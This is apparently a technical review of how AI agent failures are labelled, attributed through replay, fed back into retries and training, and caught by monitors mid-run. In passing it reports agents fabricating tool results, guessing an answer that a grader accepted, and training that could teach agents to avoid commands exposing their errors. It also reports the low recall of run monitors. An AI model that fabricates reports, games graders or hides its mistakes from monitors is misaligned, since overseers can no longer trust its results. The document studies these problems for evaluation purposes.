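Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a few human labels with many model labels. People label a small random sample of runs and measure how much the model overcounts or undercounts in that sample. They then subtract the difference from the model's rate on the remaining runs. With 1 for a run that has the failure and 0 for one that doesn't, the formula is

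corrected rate = model's rate on the remaining runs − average of (model's label − human label) in the sample

Suppose people read 200 randomly chosen runs and find that 52 of them (26%) skipped verification. The model flags 42 of the 200, missing 14 real cases and wrongly flagging 4 others. It therefore undercounts by 10 runs, or 5 percentage points. If it flags 20% of another 5,000 runs, adding those 5 points gives a corrected rate of 25%.

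The margin of error is about 4 points, compared with 6 points for the human sample alone. Without the model's labels, people would have to read about 410 runs to reach the same precision, roughly 210 more than they do with them.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that this method gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. They apply it to benchmark scores and to preferences between two answers, but it works for any yes-or-no label, including whether a failure mode is present.

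Their proof requires a random human sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference is increasingly used in AI evaluation, and that most of these uses assume earlier results do not influence which items people label. A team that keeps reading whichever runs look most interesting would break this assumption.

For rare failures, the basic method can be worse than ignoring the model. In the example with a true rate of 1%, false flags outnumber real cases so heavily that they mainly add noise. With many remaining runs, compared with the human sample alone, Chen's formulas give an estimate with about three times the variance, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate has about five times.

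A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they contain little information. Here the weight would be about 0.2, and the variance would be about 16% lower than with the human sample alone. The gain is small, and 200 random runs would still include only about two examples of the failure. To study that failure, people need to read more of the runs where it is likely to occur.

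### Choosing which runs people should read

Some researchers already divide the work according to what each method does well. *Transect* (2026) presents a software package with "structural" scanners, which extract information from logs without using a model, and "judged" scanners, which call one. The built-in judged scanners are off by default. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of online shopping agents, a program extracted which products each agent viewed, and a researcher labelled the agent's reasoning.

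A team that wants both examples and reliable rates could combine the methods as follows:

1. Rules search all the runs for signs of trouble, such as tool errors or a run that nearly reached its step limit.
2. A language model labels all the runs, or, if that costs too much, the runs the rules selected and a random sample of the rest.
3. People read random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged runs without seeing the model's labels.
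4. The team calculates the failure rate in each group and weights it by the size of the group.
5. People also review unclear cases separately and use them to improve the definitions.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests several other signs for the first stage, including successful runs with surprisingly few steps and agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. It also recommends comparing rules with model labels, because runs where the two disagree are often worth reading.

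Successful runs are worth checking too, because some pass despite a flawed process. According to *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), *AgentLens* found that 10.7% of the passing coding runs it examined had a deficient process, such as blind retries or missing verification.

*OpenClawBench* (2026) provides rules for the last stage. A run goes to human review if the record is cut off, the labels contradict each other, nobody can reliably tell where the fault began, or the failure doesn't fit the taxonomy. The benchmark keeps these runs to improve the taxonomy but leaves them out of the standard training and test data.

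Reviewing only suspicious or unclear runs would miss failures that neither the rules nor the model flags. Signals that take little compute can miss many failures. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), a method that used only the agent's visible behaviour detected about 44% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The method had to decide before a run ended, which is harder than choosing among finished runs, but the result suggests why people should also read a random sample of unflagged runs.

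The earlier example of 10,000 runs shows how much this sample matters. Suppose people read 100 of the 354 flagged runs and find 22 real cases, which suggests about 78 among all the flagged runs. They also read 300 of the 9,646 unflagged runs and find none. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain the failure, or about 96 more cases.

Allowing for chance in both samples, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 2%. This estimate is far better than the model's uncorrected 3.5%, but only a little more precise than reading 400 runs at random, which would typically give a range of about 0.3% to 2.5%. The main benefit is that the team has 22 confirmed cases to study, instead of the four or so that a random sample would contain.

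The model misses 23% of real cases, though this audit could be misread as showing that it misses none, because all 22 real cases in it came from the flagged group. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking a balanced sample with runs from each category. This helps the team find enough examples, but the team has to reweight the results before calculating recall or an overall rate.

A sample with natural proportions needs no reweighting but may contain too few failures. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items have defects. A representative sample of 100 would contain only two, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

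According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, how many runs people should read to validate a model is still an open question. The researchers chose 25% of their dataset for the refusal study but offer no general rule. They also say that anyone who switches to a different model has to validate the whole setup again, so people have to repeat the check with each switch.

### Comparing the methods at equal budget

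The published costs and error rates come from different runs, models and failure modes, so readers cannot tell from them which method would give the best results for a fixed budget. Researchers could test this by giving the same few thousand runs to four teams, three using one method each and the fourth combining all three methods. Each team would have the same budget for model calls and wages, including wages for time spent writing rules, testing prompts and checking labels.

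The organisers would also need reference labels from outside the teams. Several experts could independently read a large random sample, with access to the agents' files and environments, and then examine the cases where the teams disagreed. The organisers could compare how accurately each team estimated the rates of common and rare failures, how many real failure modes it found, and how much its results changed when another team repeated the work.

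This test would need more than a few hundred runs, because a failure that affects 1% of runs would appear only two or three times in a sample that size. One lucky find could then change which method seemed best.

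## Does the record show the cause, or must the run be repeated?

A fault may not have caused a run to fail, even if it was labelled and counted correctly. A step is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted differently at that step, but a record contains only what the agent did.

People who rely on careful reading argue that the record and knowledge of the software are often enough to identify the cause. In the website run from Terminal-Bench, anyone who knows git can tell that staging files outside a repository had to fail. Some automated methods also work this way. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts a model to identify, from the record alone, the error without which the run would have succeeded.

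Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it by reading a finished run. They want researchers to restore the agent's situation partway through the run, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. Two language-model annotators sorted 41 papers on agent failures. One found only one paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

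Each side is partly right about the website run. A reader can establish from the record that the wrong folder led to the git error, but not whether the site would have passed the tests from the right folder, because GPT-5 might have made another mistake that the tests never reached.

### Measuring the effect of a step

The definition of a decisive step used for Who&When treats success as fixed once someone has corrected the step. In practice, an agent that continues twice from the same point may succeed once and fail once, so the effect of a correction is a difference between two probabilities:

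effect = P(success | continue from the corrected step) − P(success | continue from the original step)

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) estimate both probabilities with five continuations each. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. To measure how often agents recover without help, they picked a random step in each of 62 failed runs, repeated the agent's own action and let it continue. It succeeded 27.7% of the time. Comparing these continuations only with the recorded failures would count those successes as repairs, even though nothing had been changed.

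*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains why the control must also be a fresh continuation. Suppose a support agent looks up an order and then wrongly decides to refund it. If researchers redo the harmless lookup, the agent also makes the refund decision again and may get it right this time. The lookup then appears to have caused the failure. Fresh continuations from the original lookup would recover just as often, so subtracting their recovery rate removes the false effect.

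A few continuations are rarely enough to show that a correction helped. Suppose an agent succeeds in 0 of 10 continuations from the original step and 4 of 10 from the corrected one. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, so a difference this large would not be very surprising even if the correction did nothing. With 5 successes instead of 4, p falls to about 0.03.

With ten continuations in each of two groups, testing one step takes 20 continuations, and testing every step of a 60-step run takes 1,200. The agent would generate about 35,000 new steps, equivalent to 590 complete runs. Doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the number of new steps, because there are twice as many steps to test and each continuation is twice as long on average. Testing 60 steps at the 5% level could also flag about three of them by chance.

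Reading the records first can reduce the need for reruns by narrowing the search to a few possible causes. In *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), an analysis agent reads the records and uses replay only when the cause is still unclear. It also keeps the replay short by resampling a single decision with and without a change to the text that the agent being diagnosed sees.

### Labels made by replay

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label more than 2,000 runs. For each failed run, the model DeepSeek-R1 receives the record, any error messages and the reference solution. It proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system regenerates the rest of the run. If the run still fails, the model moves to the next step. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive step.

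The published procedure replays each correction once and has no control, which biases it towards blaming early steps. Suppose the decisive step is the tenth, and any continuation from an earlier step has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. The search would then stop too early in 37% of runs. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a related weakness, because it counts a step as responsible if any one of several replacements leads to success. With five replacements and the same 5% chance, it would count 23% of irrelevant steps as responsible.

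AgenTracer also creates failures by fault injection. It takes a successful run, corrupts a randomly chosen step, and keeps the new run if it fails. It then treats the corrupted step as decisive "by definition". But an agent that succeeded once may fail on the next attempt without any corruption, so the corruption may not have caused the failure. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. Those were complete reruns of difficult web tasks, so the rate may be much lower for AgenTracer's runs. Continuing AgenTracer's runs from the original, uncorrupted step would measure that rate.

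Planted faults may also differ from natural ones in ways that matter for replay. An agent's own mistake often reflects a belief it still holds, so the agent may repeat it after being corrected once, whereas a planted mistake has no such belief behind it. Planted faults also differ because the dataset excludes any that the agent notices and repairs.

### Attempts to repair failed runs

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. It divides a failed run into separate attempts, each starting with a new plan, and a model proposes what went wrong in each. DoVer then edits the plan or an instruction to one of the agents, restores the state at that point and lets the agents continue from there three times. The agents used GPT-4o.

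Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, which feeds recorded model and tool responses back to the agents up to a chosen point and then lets them act freely. They tested it on 536 failures by three multi-agent systems. When a monitor found a symptom, such as repeated actions or an ignored constraint, the agents received an instruction to deal with it.

In ReplayRCA, a model reads the failed run and replaces one action. The table gives the result for Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, although no difference between the models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

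| Experiment | Continuations per repair | Success after repair | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer, Who&When tasks | 3 | 17.6% | The original failure |
| DoVer, easier GAIA tasks | 3 | 27.5% | The original failure |
| DoVer, mathematics problems | 3 | 49.0% | The original failure |
| Luan and colleagues | 1 | 20.2% | 3.7% with an intervention at a random step; 6.9% with up to three complete reruns |
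| Canale and Soulis | 5 | 55.8% | 4.5% from the same step with the original action |

The tasks and agents differ too much to rank the methods by these success rates. The comparisons are more informative. DoVer's rates include any successes the agents would have had without the edits, so they are upper limits on the edits' average effect. This matters most for the mathematics problems, because the system had solved 91% of them on its first attempt and some of the failures may have needed only another try.

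Luan's figures are good evidence that a targeted repair helps more than just letting the agent try again. They don't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right step, because the interventions at random steps also lacked the advice about symptoms.

A rerun can also succeed while the original fault remains. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents failed because the pages they extracted did not contain the snowfall observations. On a complete rerun, they still lacked the data, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns and the grader accepted the answer.

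An unsuccessful repair does not refute a diagnosis either. In DoVer, between 29% and 67% of the hypotheses about web tasks remained inconclusive, often because an agent could not carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the system instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one page instead. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer repaired three runs that had been inconclusive.

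### Did the ChatDev repairs confirm MAST?

Cemri and colleagues reported gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points after changing ChatDev, but these come from only 32 programming tasks. ChatDev solved 8 tasks (25.0%) at first, 11 (34.4%) after the first change and 13 (40.6%) after the second. If the results are treated as independent samples, Fisher's test gives p-values of about 0.58 and 0.29, so either gain could easily be chance. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the gains were 0.7 and 1.9 points.

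Each change also affected more than one thing. The first gave senior agents the final say and told the reviewing agents to look for edge cases. The main text describes the second as an added verification step, but according to the appendix, it replaced a one-way workflow with a loop. The loop continues until the chief technology officer agent accepts the reviews or the system reaches a limit, so it gives ChatDev more chances to rewrite the program as well as more checking.

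If the diagnosis is right, a fix based on it should make the labelled failure mode rarer and leave unrelated modes about the same. Cemri and colleagues report a decrease across the different modes, which suggests a general improvement.

Stronger evidence comes from a system for solving mathematics problems, tested six times on 200 problems in each configuration. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt with a section on verification raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but adding a separate verifier agent raised it only to 85.50%, which was not a significant gain. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%. These results show that better design can improve a system, but if missing verification had been the main fault, the verifier should have helped GPT-4 too.

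### Restoring the agent's situation

A replay tests the intended step only if the agent resumes in the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed sequence of correct actions. Continuations from the restored states differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference.

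Five copies of each restored state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The problem may not matter much for estimating an effect, because the estimate averages over random events. The final grade was the same in every case, but nobody has measured whether such differences change how a language model behaves.

Outside a simulation, the environment may change between the original run and the replay. In one of Luan's replays, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run. Agents also take actions that nobody can undo. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples, and describes repeated continuations as infeasible at scale for such agents. A company that replays a refund in a copy of its database still can't reproduce a real customer's reaction.

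Changing the record without changing the environment can also make the two contradict each other. Suppose researchers restart the website run at step 10 and edit the history to show that the `cd` command worked. The finished pages would still be in `/app`, a mismatch that could never arise in a real run. To avoid it, the researchers would have to move the pages as well or restart from step 2.

### Corrections that do the agent's work

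A corrected run can succeed just because the correction supplied the answer. AgenTracer gives its correcting model the reference solution. The model is instructed to fix only the local error, but even a small hint may be enough. Canale and Soulis limit this risk by withholding the reason for the failure, restricting the correction to a single action, and deleting or shortening any free text in that action.

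Even so, a single replacement action can complete the task by itself. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing required content. Nine models each rewrote that email at step 43, and the continuations succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with one out of five for the original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised success from none to three out of five. The corrected emails mainly show that the other models could write them. The lookup is better evidence that the agent had lacked information, because the agent still had to work out the rest.

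Both repairs count as valid in ReplayRCA, and Canale and Soulis say explicitly that an effective intervention need not be at the root cause.

### Runs with several decisive faults, or none

Replaying a run with one correction at a time can miss two faults that are each enough to ruin it, such as a misread year and an unrelated arithmetic mistake, because fixing one leaves the other in place. Researchers would have to correct both at once, and a 60-step run contains 1,770 pairs of steps. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore reports sets of repairs, which, unlike a ranking of single steps, can show whether two corrections must be made together or each work alone.

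Other failures have no step that made success impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied 596 failed customer-service runs on τ-bench. After each change an agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained a change that made that state unreachable. In most of the others, the agent stopped too soon. The share of failed runs with such a change varied from 0% to 87.4% across the benchmarks and agents they examined.

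This check takes little compute because it replays database operations without running the agent again. However, it finds a point of no return, which is different from a step that affects the outcome. An agent that stops too soon can still succeed if someone replaces its last action with the missing one. In ReplayRCA, models chose the final step in 117 diagnoses, typically where one action was missing, and 90% of the continuations succeeded.

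### Faults that need no replay

Some claims about a run don't depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If an agent reports a test result that no tool returned, a reader can confirm the fabrication by comparing the report with the logged tool outputs. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the deletion is itself the harm. Replaying these runs would add little to the case for preventing either behaviour.

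Fabrication in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure. In Zhao and colleagues' data from Terminal-Bench, most fabrication began at or after the point where the run had become unrecoverable, so preventing it in those runs would have made the agents more honest but would not have made them succeed.

### A test for careful readers

Researchers could test how well reading a log identifies the cause of a failure by having people and models record their diagnoses before any replay. Each reader would name a step, a replacement action and the expected effect. The researchers would then compare the results of that repair with reruns that keep the original action, and with an equally informative repair at another step. The second comparison matters most because a repair that works no better than one elsewhere does not support the reader's choice of step.

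ReplayRCA includes a partial version of this test. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 percentage points when it could choose any step to change, and by 28.1 points when it had to change the last one. Choosing the step clearly helped, but changing the last step, which takes no diagnosis to find, still produced more than half of the gain. All 62 failures came from small models in one simulated shop, 41 of them from a single model, so this proportion could be very different elsewhere.

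If the repairs that readers propose from the record consistently work better than the alternatives on new kinds of task, engineers could diagnose most failures by reading the record and replay only a sample as a check. If repairs at other steps worked as well, the readers would still have found useful places to intervene, but their explanations of the cause would remain unconfirmed.

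## Can explanations of failed runs improve later attempts and training?

A convincing explanation of a failure improves later runs only if it changes what an agent does. A fair explanation of the website run from Terminal-Bench is that the agent never checked which folder it was in. On a second attempt at the same task, a developer could tell the agent that its first `cd` had not changed its folder. For later tasks, the developer could add a standing rule to print the current folder before building anything. In training, the developer could penalise step 2 or show the model examples of agents that do check.

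The damage from a wrong explanation depends on how it is used. A misleading note wastes one attempt, but a misleading rule affects every later task until someone removes it. A misleading training signal changes the model itself, which makes the error much harder to find.

### A second attempt at the same task

The idea of guiding a retry with a written explanation goes back to Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023). After failing a task, the agent analyses what it did and reads this analysis before trying again, with no change to the model's weights.

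In *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave agents more specific feedback. They sort an agent's faults by module (memory, reflection, planning and action), with another category for system-level problems. Their dataset contains 200 annotated failed runs from ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. Their tool, AgentDebug, labels the faults in a failed run, looks for the one that led to the failure, and gives the agent advice on correcting it. Task success rose by up to 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 40% to about 50%.

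A guided retry is evidence that the advice helps only if the retry beats an unguided one, as Luan's repairs in the previous section clearly did.

In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit on cloud-computing incidents. For each of 37 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, a model based on Qwen3-14B read the failed run and a successful run on a similar fault, then wrote a corrected list of commands. Another agent, also using Qwen3-14B, attempted each task five times with this list as guidance.

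The agent succeeded in 55 of 185 attempts with the lists and 46 without them. Most of the gain came from detection tasks, where the agent only has to report whether something is wrong. The number of tasks it solved at least once fell from 20 to 18, so the lists made it more consistent but didn't enable it to solve more tasks. For an agent that had already been trained on successful runs, the lists raised the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

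The researchers trained both models only on successful runs, although the subtitle of *AOI* describes failed runs as "training signals". They used the failed runs as input when testing the system. They didn't test guidance based on the successful run alone, so the failed run may have contributed little.

In *NLPG*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a diagnosis was correct and whether it helped. They used IFBench, which tests whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as including a particular punctuation mark. A program checks each instruction, so researchers know which ones a response has broken. Of 98 diagnoses, about 78% matched an instruction that the response had broken.

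The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B to revise its own failed responses using the diagnoses, and it fixed 8 of 91. Even if all eight repairs came from correct diagnoses, about nine in ten correct diagnoses led to no repair. The model was small, and a diagnosis does not give a model the ability to avoid the mistake.

### Prompts and rules for later tasks

Many tasks can't be repeated, so some researchers try to extract lessons that apply to new ones. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained a model called a reflector to do this. It reads three or five of an agent's runs, writes an analysis, and rewrites the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions). During training, the reflector's reward is the agent's success rate when it repeats the same tasks with the new prompt, so a wrong analysis isn't penalized if the prompt works.

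On types of task missing from its training data, the trained reflector beat an untrained copy of the same model in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 6 points. In household tasks that involve cooling an object, for example, the agent succeeded 13.3% of the time with its initial prompt, 42.4% with prompts from the untrained reflector and 49.2% with prompts from the trained one.

The improvement over the initial prompt is probably overstated. In each test, the reflector wrote ten prompts, and the researchers reported the one that scored best on the evaluation tasks. If ten prompts all had a true success rate of 30% and were tested on 30 tasks, the best would score about 43% on average by luck. The comparison between the two reflectors is fairer because each had ten tries.

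In one cooling task, the reflector wrote that the agent had failed to find "a cool potato", although the agent itself was supposed to cool the potato. The reflector still correctly advised the agent to go to the fridge.

Liu and colleagues work with agents made up of several modules, such as one that writes search queries and one that writes the answer. After a failure, a critic model works backwards from the wrong answer through the modules and proposes a correction for each one that may have contributed. Liu and colleagues call these corrections natural-language policy gradients, by analogy with the gradients used to train neural networks, although the method calculates no derivatives.

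A correction gets a higher priority if it recurs across runs:

priority = (runs that support the correction / evaluated runs for that module) × critic's confidence

For example, a correction supported by 12 of 60 runs, with a confidence of 0.8, has a priority of 0.16. Only the corrections with the highest priority go into the module's prompt. Before adopting a new set of rules, the system tests it on separate validation tasks and keeps the old set if the new one does not improve results.

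The table shows average scores with Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks covering multi-step questions, instruction following and fact checking. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method, used here with rewards based only on the outcome. GEPA uses written reflections on earlier runs to rewrite whole prompts.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 38.2% |
| GRPO | 39.3% |
| GEPA | 51.1% |
| NLPG | 59.0% |

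On 150 IFBench tasks, removing the written corrections lowered accuracy by 5.3 points (about eight tasks), and removing the assignment of blame to particular modules lowered it by 3.3 points (about five tasks).

Some of the improvement may come from learning what the grader accepts. In one example, the agent found all the documents it needed but answered "musician" when the benchmark's answer was "guitarist". Adding a rule to be more specific fixed the answer. The first answer was true, but the benchmark required an exact match.

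### What AdaMAST's taxonomies improved

Cemri and colleagues tested whether AdaMAST's system-specific lists of failure codes are more useful than free-form explanations. In their first experiment, a search program repeatedly rewrote an agent system's code and kept the versions that scored well. The model proposing the changes read either a free-form reflection on the failed runs or a list of failure codes with quoted evidence.

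Systems developed with the codes scored 3.5 to 7.5 points higher on all five benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks had only 30 or 40 test problems, so the gains there were one to three problems. On the largest test, which had 655 olympiad problems, the system developed with AdaMAST's codes solved 91.9%, compared with 89.5% using the fixed MAST list and 87.9% using free-form reflection. Each figure comes from a single search, and another search could give different results.

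During the olympiad search, one code described the coordinating agent as combining conflicting answers badly. The next improved version used the verifier's verdict to raise an answer's score, rather than only to accept or reject the answer. The code gave the model something specific to change, though the new version solved only about one more of the 20 problems used during the search.

In a second experiment, agents fixing software bugs paused at set points to check their recent work. SWE-agent with GPT-5 solved 50% of 50 tasks without these checks, 60% when it wrote a free-form reflection, 68% with the MAST list and 70% with AdaMAST's taxonomy. The last two results differ by one task, so most of the benefit came from checking and from having a list of common failures. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 96 of 150 attempts without a list, 101 with MAST and 106 with AdaMAST.

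### Failed attempts as training data

In GRPO training, a model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. In *MENTOR*, Yue, Yu and colleagues (2026) use explanations to let the model learn from such problems. They tested their method on mathematics and programming problems, not on agents that use tools.

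When the model in training fails all four attempts at a problem, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the attempts and the correct answer and writes keywords describing the error. It turns these into a hint, checks the hint for quality and revises it if necessary. The model in training then tries the problem again with the hint and learns from any successes.

On a question about whether a certain kind of mathematical set exists, all four attempts wrongly answered "no". After the hint, at least three of the four new attempts answered "yes". But the model that wrote the hint had the answer, and on a yes-or-no question even a slight suggestion that the first answer was wrong can earn the reward. The quality check is meant to prevent such leaks.

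The table shows average accuracy on mathematics problems for Qwen3-4B.

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 79.65% |
| GRPO with outcome rewards only | 82.76% |
| GRPO with the best set of pre-written hints | 83.81% |
| MENTOR, using the diagnostic keywords as the hint | 83.04% |
| MENTOR, writing hints without a diagnosis | 83.21% |
| MENTOR, without the quality check | 85.43% |
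| Full MENTOR | 87.71% |

The keywords alone were barely better than no explanation. The diagnosis helped only after the larger model turned it into advice, and advice that wasn't based on a diagnosis was much less useful.

Most of the average comes from 2,500 validation problems in the same collection as the training problems, where MENTOR beat GRPO by 6.2 points. Based on the published percentages, its lead on the other 974 problems was only 1.8 points for Qwen3-4B and between 3 and 8 points for the three other models. The paper's best-known figure, a gain of 78.3%, is relative to an untrained Llama model. That model's accuracy was 27.3% after training with GRPO and 33.1% with MENTOR.

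*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) changes the goal of a failed run instead of explaining the fault. Suppose an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven, and picks one that is slightly too expensive. The run fails its original task but is a good example of how to compare suppliers. A language model writes a new goal that the run achieves, and a second model has to confirm that the two match. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for training agents such as robots.

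Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, and trained several models on them. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B then did on 200 new tasks.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Relabelling with random goals | 20.4% |
| Relabelling with matching goals | 26.5% |

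Matching goals gave scores 6.1 points higher than random ones. This is good evidence that the new labels carry useful information, but they describe what the agent achieved, not what it did wrong. Relabelling could turn the website run into an example of building a site in `/app`. A model might learn to write web pages from it, but would learn nothing about checking its current folder.

Diagnosis is a small part of Ding's method, which discards runs with serious faults such as invented observations. The success rate fell to 23.8% without this failure detection.

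### The cost of penalising the wrong step

Researchers can use a diagnosis more directly in training by penalising the step it identifies. On long runs, good methods identify the decisive step correctly in roughly 30% of failures. At that rate, training on 1,000 failed runs would penalise about 300 decisive steps and about 700 others.

This could still be better than penalising the whole run. If each run has 50 steps, spreading the penalty evenly puts 2% of the blame on the decisive step. The 30% method puts an average of 30% there, or 15 times as much.

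The 700 wrong penalties matter most when they follow a pattern, because penalties on random steps are mostly noise. Attribution methods often choose the step where an error becomes visible. In the website run, that would penalise the attempt to stage the work in git, a reasonable action that revealed the mistake. Over many such runs, an agent could learn to avoid commands that expose its errors. An outcome-only reward is less likely to teach this, because it rewards those commands when they occur in successful runs.

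Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDisaster*, derive step-level rewards from rules instead of explanations. Their agents analyse satellite images and maps of disasters. Before a specialist agent acts, a coordinating agent specifies its output type, required evidence and format. A step that breaks these requirements counts as a violation. Violations are easier to verify than an explanation of why a run failed, but a step can meet every requirement and still be a bad decision.

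### When does a gain support the explanation?

An agent may score better after receiving an explanation of its failure even if the explanation is wrong. It may have benefited from another attempt, from knowing that it had failed, or from general advice that would have helped on any task. To rule these out, researchers need to compare attempts that use the explanation with an equal number of unguided attempts, with attempts where the agent is told only the outcome, and with attempts that use an explanation from a different run.

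| Study | Equal effort without an explanation | Outcome-only training | Generic or mismatched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Shalev and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, later tasks | Yes | Yes, for one model | No |
| Cemri and colleagues, code search | No | No | Yes, taxonomies from other subjects |
| Yue and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, pre-written hints |
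| Ding | Yes | Yes, successful runs only | Yes, random goals |

Ding has the most complete set of controls, but its method doesn't explain failures. MENTOR lacks a control for extra attempts, so some of its successes after a hint would have happened without one. For example, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time, and four more attempts will then include a success 34% of the time.

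Two of AdaMAST's experiments show why mismatched text is a useful control. In the code search, Cemri and colleagues replaced the taxonomy for a set of science questions with two taxonomies made for other subjects. Accuracy fell from 37.8% to 33.3% with one and 35.6% with the other. The drops suggest that the content of the codes matters, but they amount to only one or two questions on a 40-question test.

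The other experiment used the codes to choose the best of five finished runs on Terminal-Bench. For one scaffold, this raised accuracy from 61.8% to 73.0%. The gain is not strong evidence for the codes, because a taxonomy made for olympiad mathematics reached 74.2% and raw excerpts from the runs did as well as the codes. The selection program could use other features of the runs, such as the number of errors, so it hardly needed a correct diagnosis.

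### How good does an explanation have to be?

Some people doubt that failure categories can teach an agent much because the labels are too coarse. "No verification", for example, doesn't specify what to verify or how. MENTOR's results support this view, since keywords alone added almost nothing. The IFBench repairs are even less encouraging, because their diagnoses often identified the exact instruction the response had broken.

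In contrast, the 14 general categories in the fixed MAST list helped SWE-agent more than free-form reflection did. A checklist may work at this stage because the agent can still inspect its files and run tests to fill in the missing details, which it cannot do when a label is attached to a finished answer.

Explanations that are often wrong can also help if someone tests their advice. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of unguided retries, 60% of retries with correct advice and 10% of retries with wrong advice. If the advice is correct 30% of the time, guided retries succeed 25% of the time (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1). Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 58% with advice and 49% without it. At these rates, advice improves the chance of success whenever it is correct more than 20% of the time.

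This calculation holds only if the agent or its developer can recognise a success. Shalev's reflector and MENTOR both had a reliable test during training, so a bad prompt or hint usually earned no reward. An agent handling a customer's refund may have no such test. Without one, nobody can discard the attempts that followed bad advice, so the explanation has to be right much more often.

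## Can a fault be recognised while the run is still going?

A developer can write advice for a second attempt after the first has ended, but a monitor that stops or corrects a run has only the steps so far to work from. In the website run from Terminal-Bench, the `cd` at step 2 printed nothing, which would look like success to a monitor at step 3. The missing output stands out only to someone who knows about the later git error.

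### A monitor that saw only part of each run

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise failures without the hindsight their annotators had. They cut off 300 failed and 300 successful runs, drawn from all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, at various points to make 2,659 partial runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each partial run without knowing the outcome and judged whether it was already unrecoverable.

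The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the lost runs. It recognised 18.2% of them when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. The median lead time was zero, so a typical alarm came at the point where the run could no longer recover. The monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point.

Stopping a run after a late alarm can still save computation, because most failed runs went on for many more steps. Intervening might also rescue the run, since an agent that did not recover by itself may recover with help.

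The requirements helped much more with some causes of failure than with others:

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |

Zhao and colleagues explain this by separating failures that are visible in an agent's behaviour from those that are visible only when the behaviour is compared with the task specification. An agent that keeps calling a missing program is clearly failing, whatever its task. A tidy CSV file, however, looks fine unless the monitor can check it against the task's requirement for JSON. Similarly, the pages in the website run were wrong only because the task required them to be inside a git repository.

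The requirements might also have helped the monitor guess which tasks were hard. Zhao and colleagues argue against this explanation because the monitor flagged only 2% to 3% of the early partial runs from successful attempts.

### When most alarms are false

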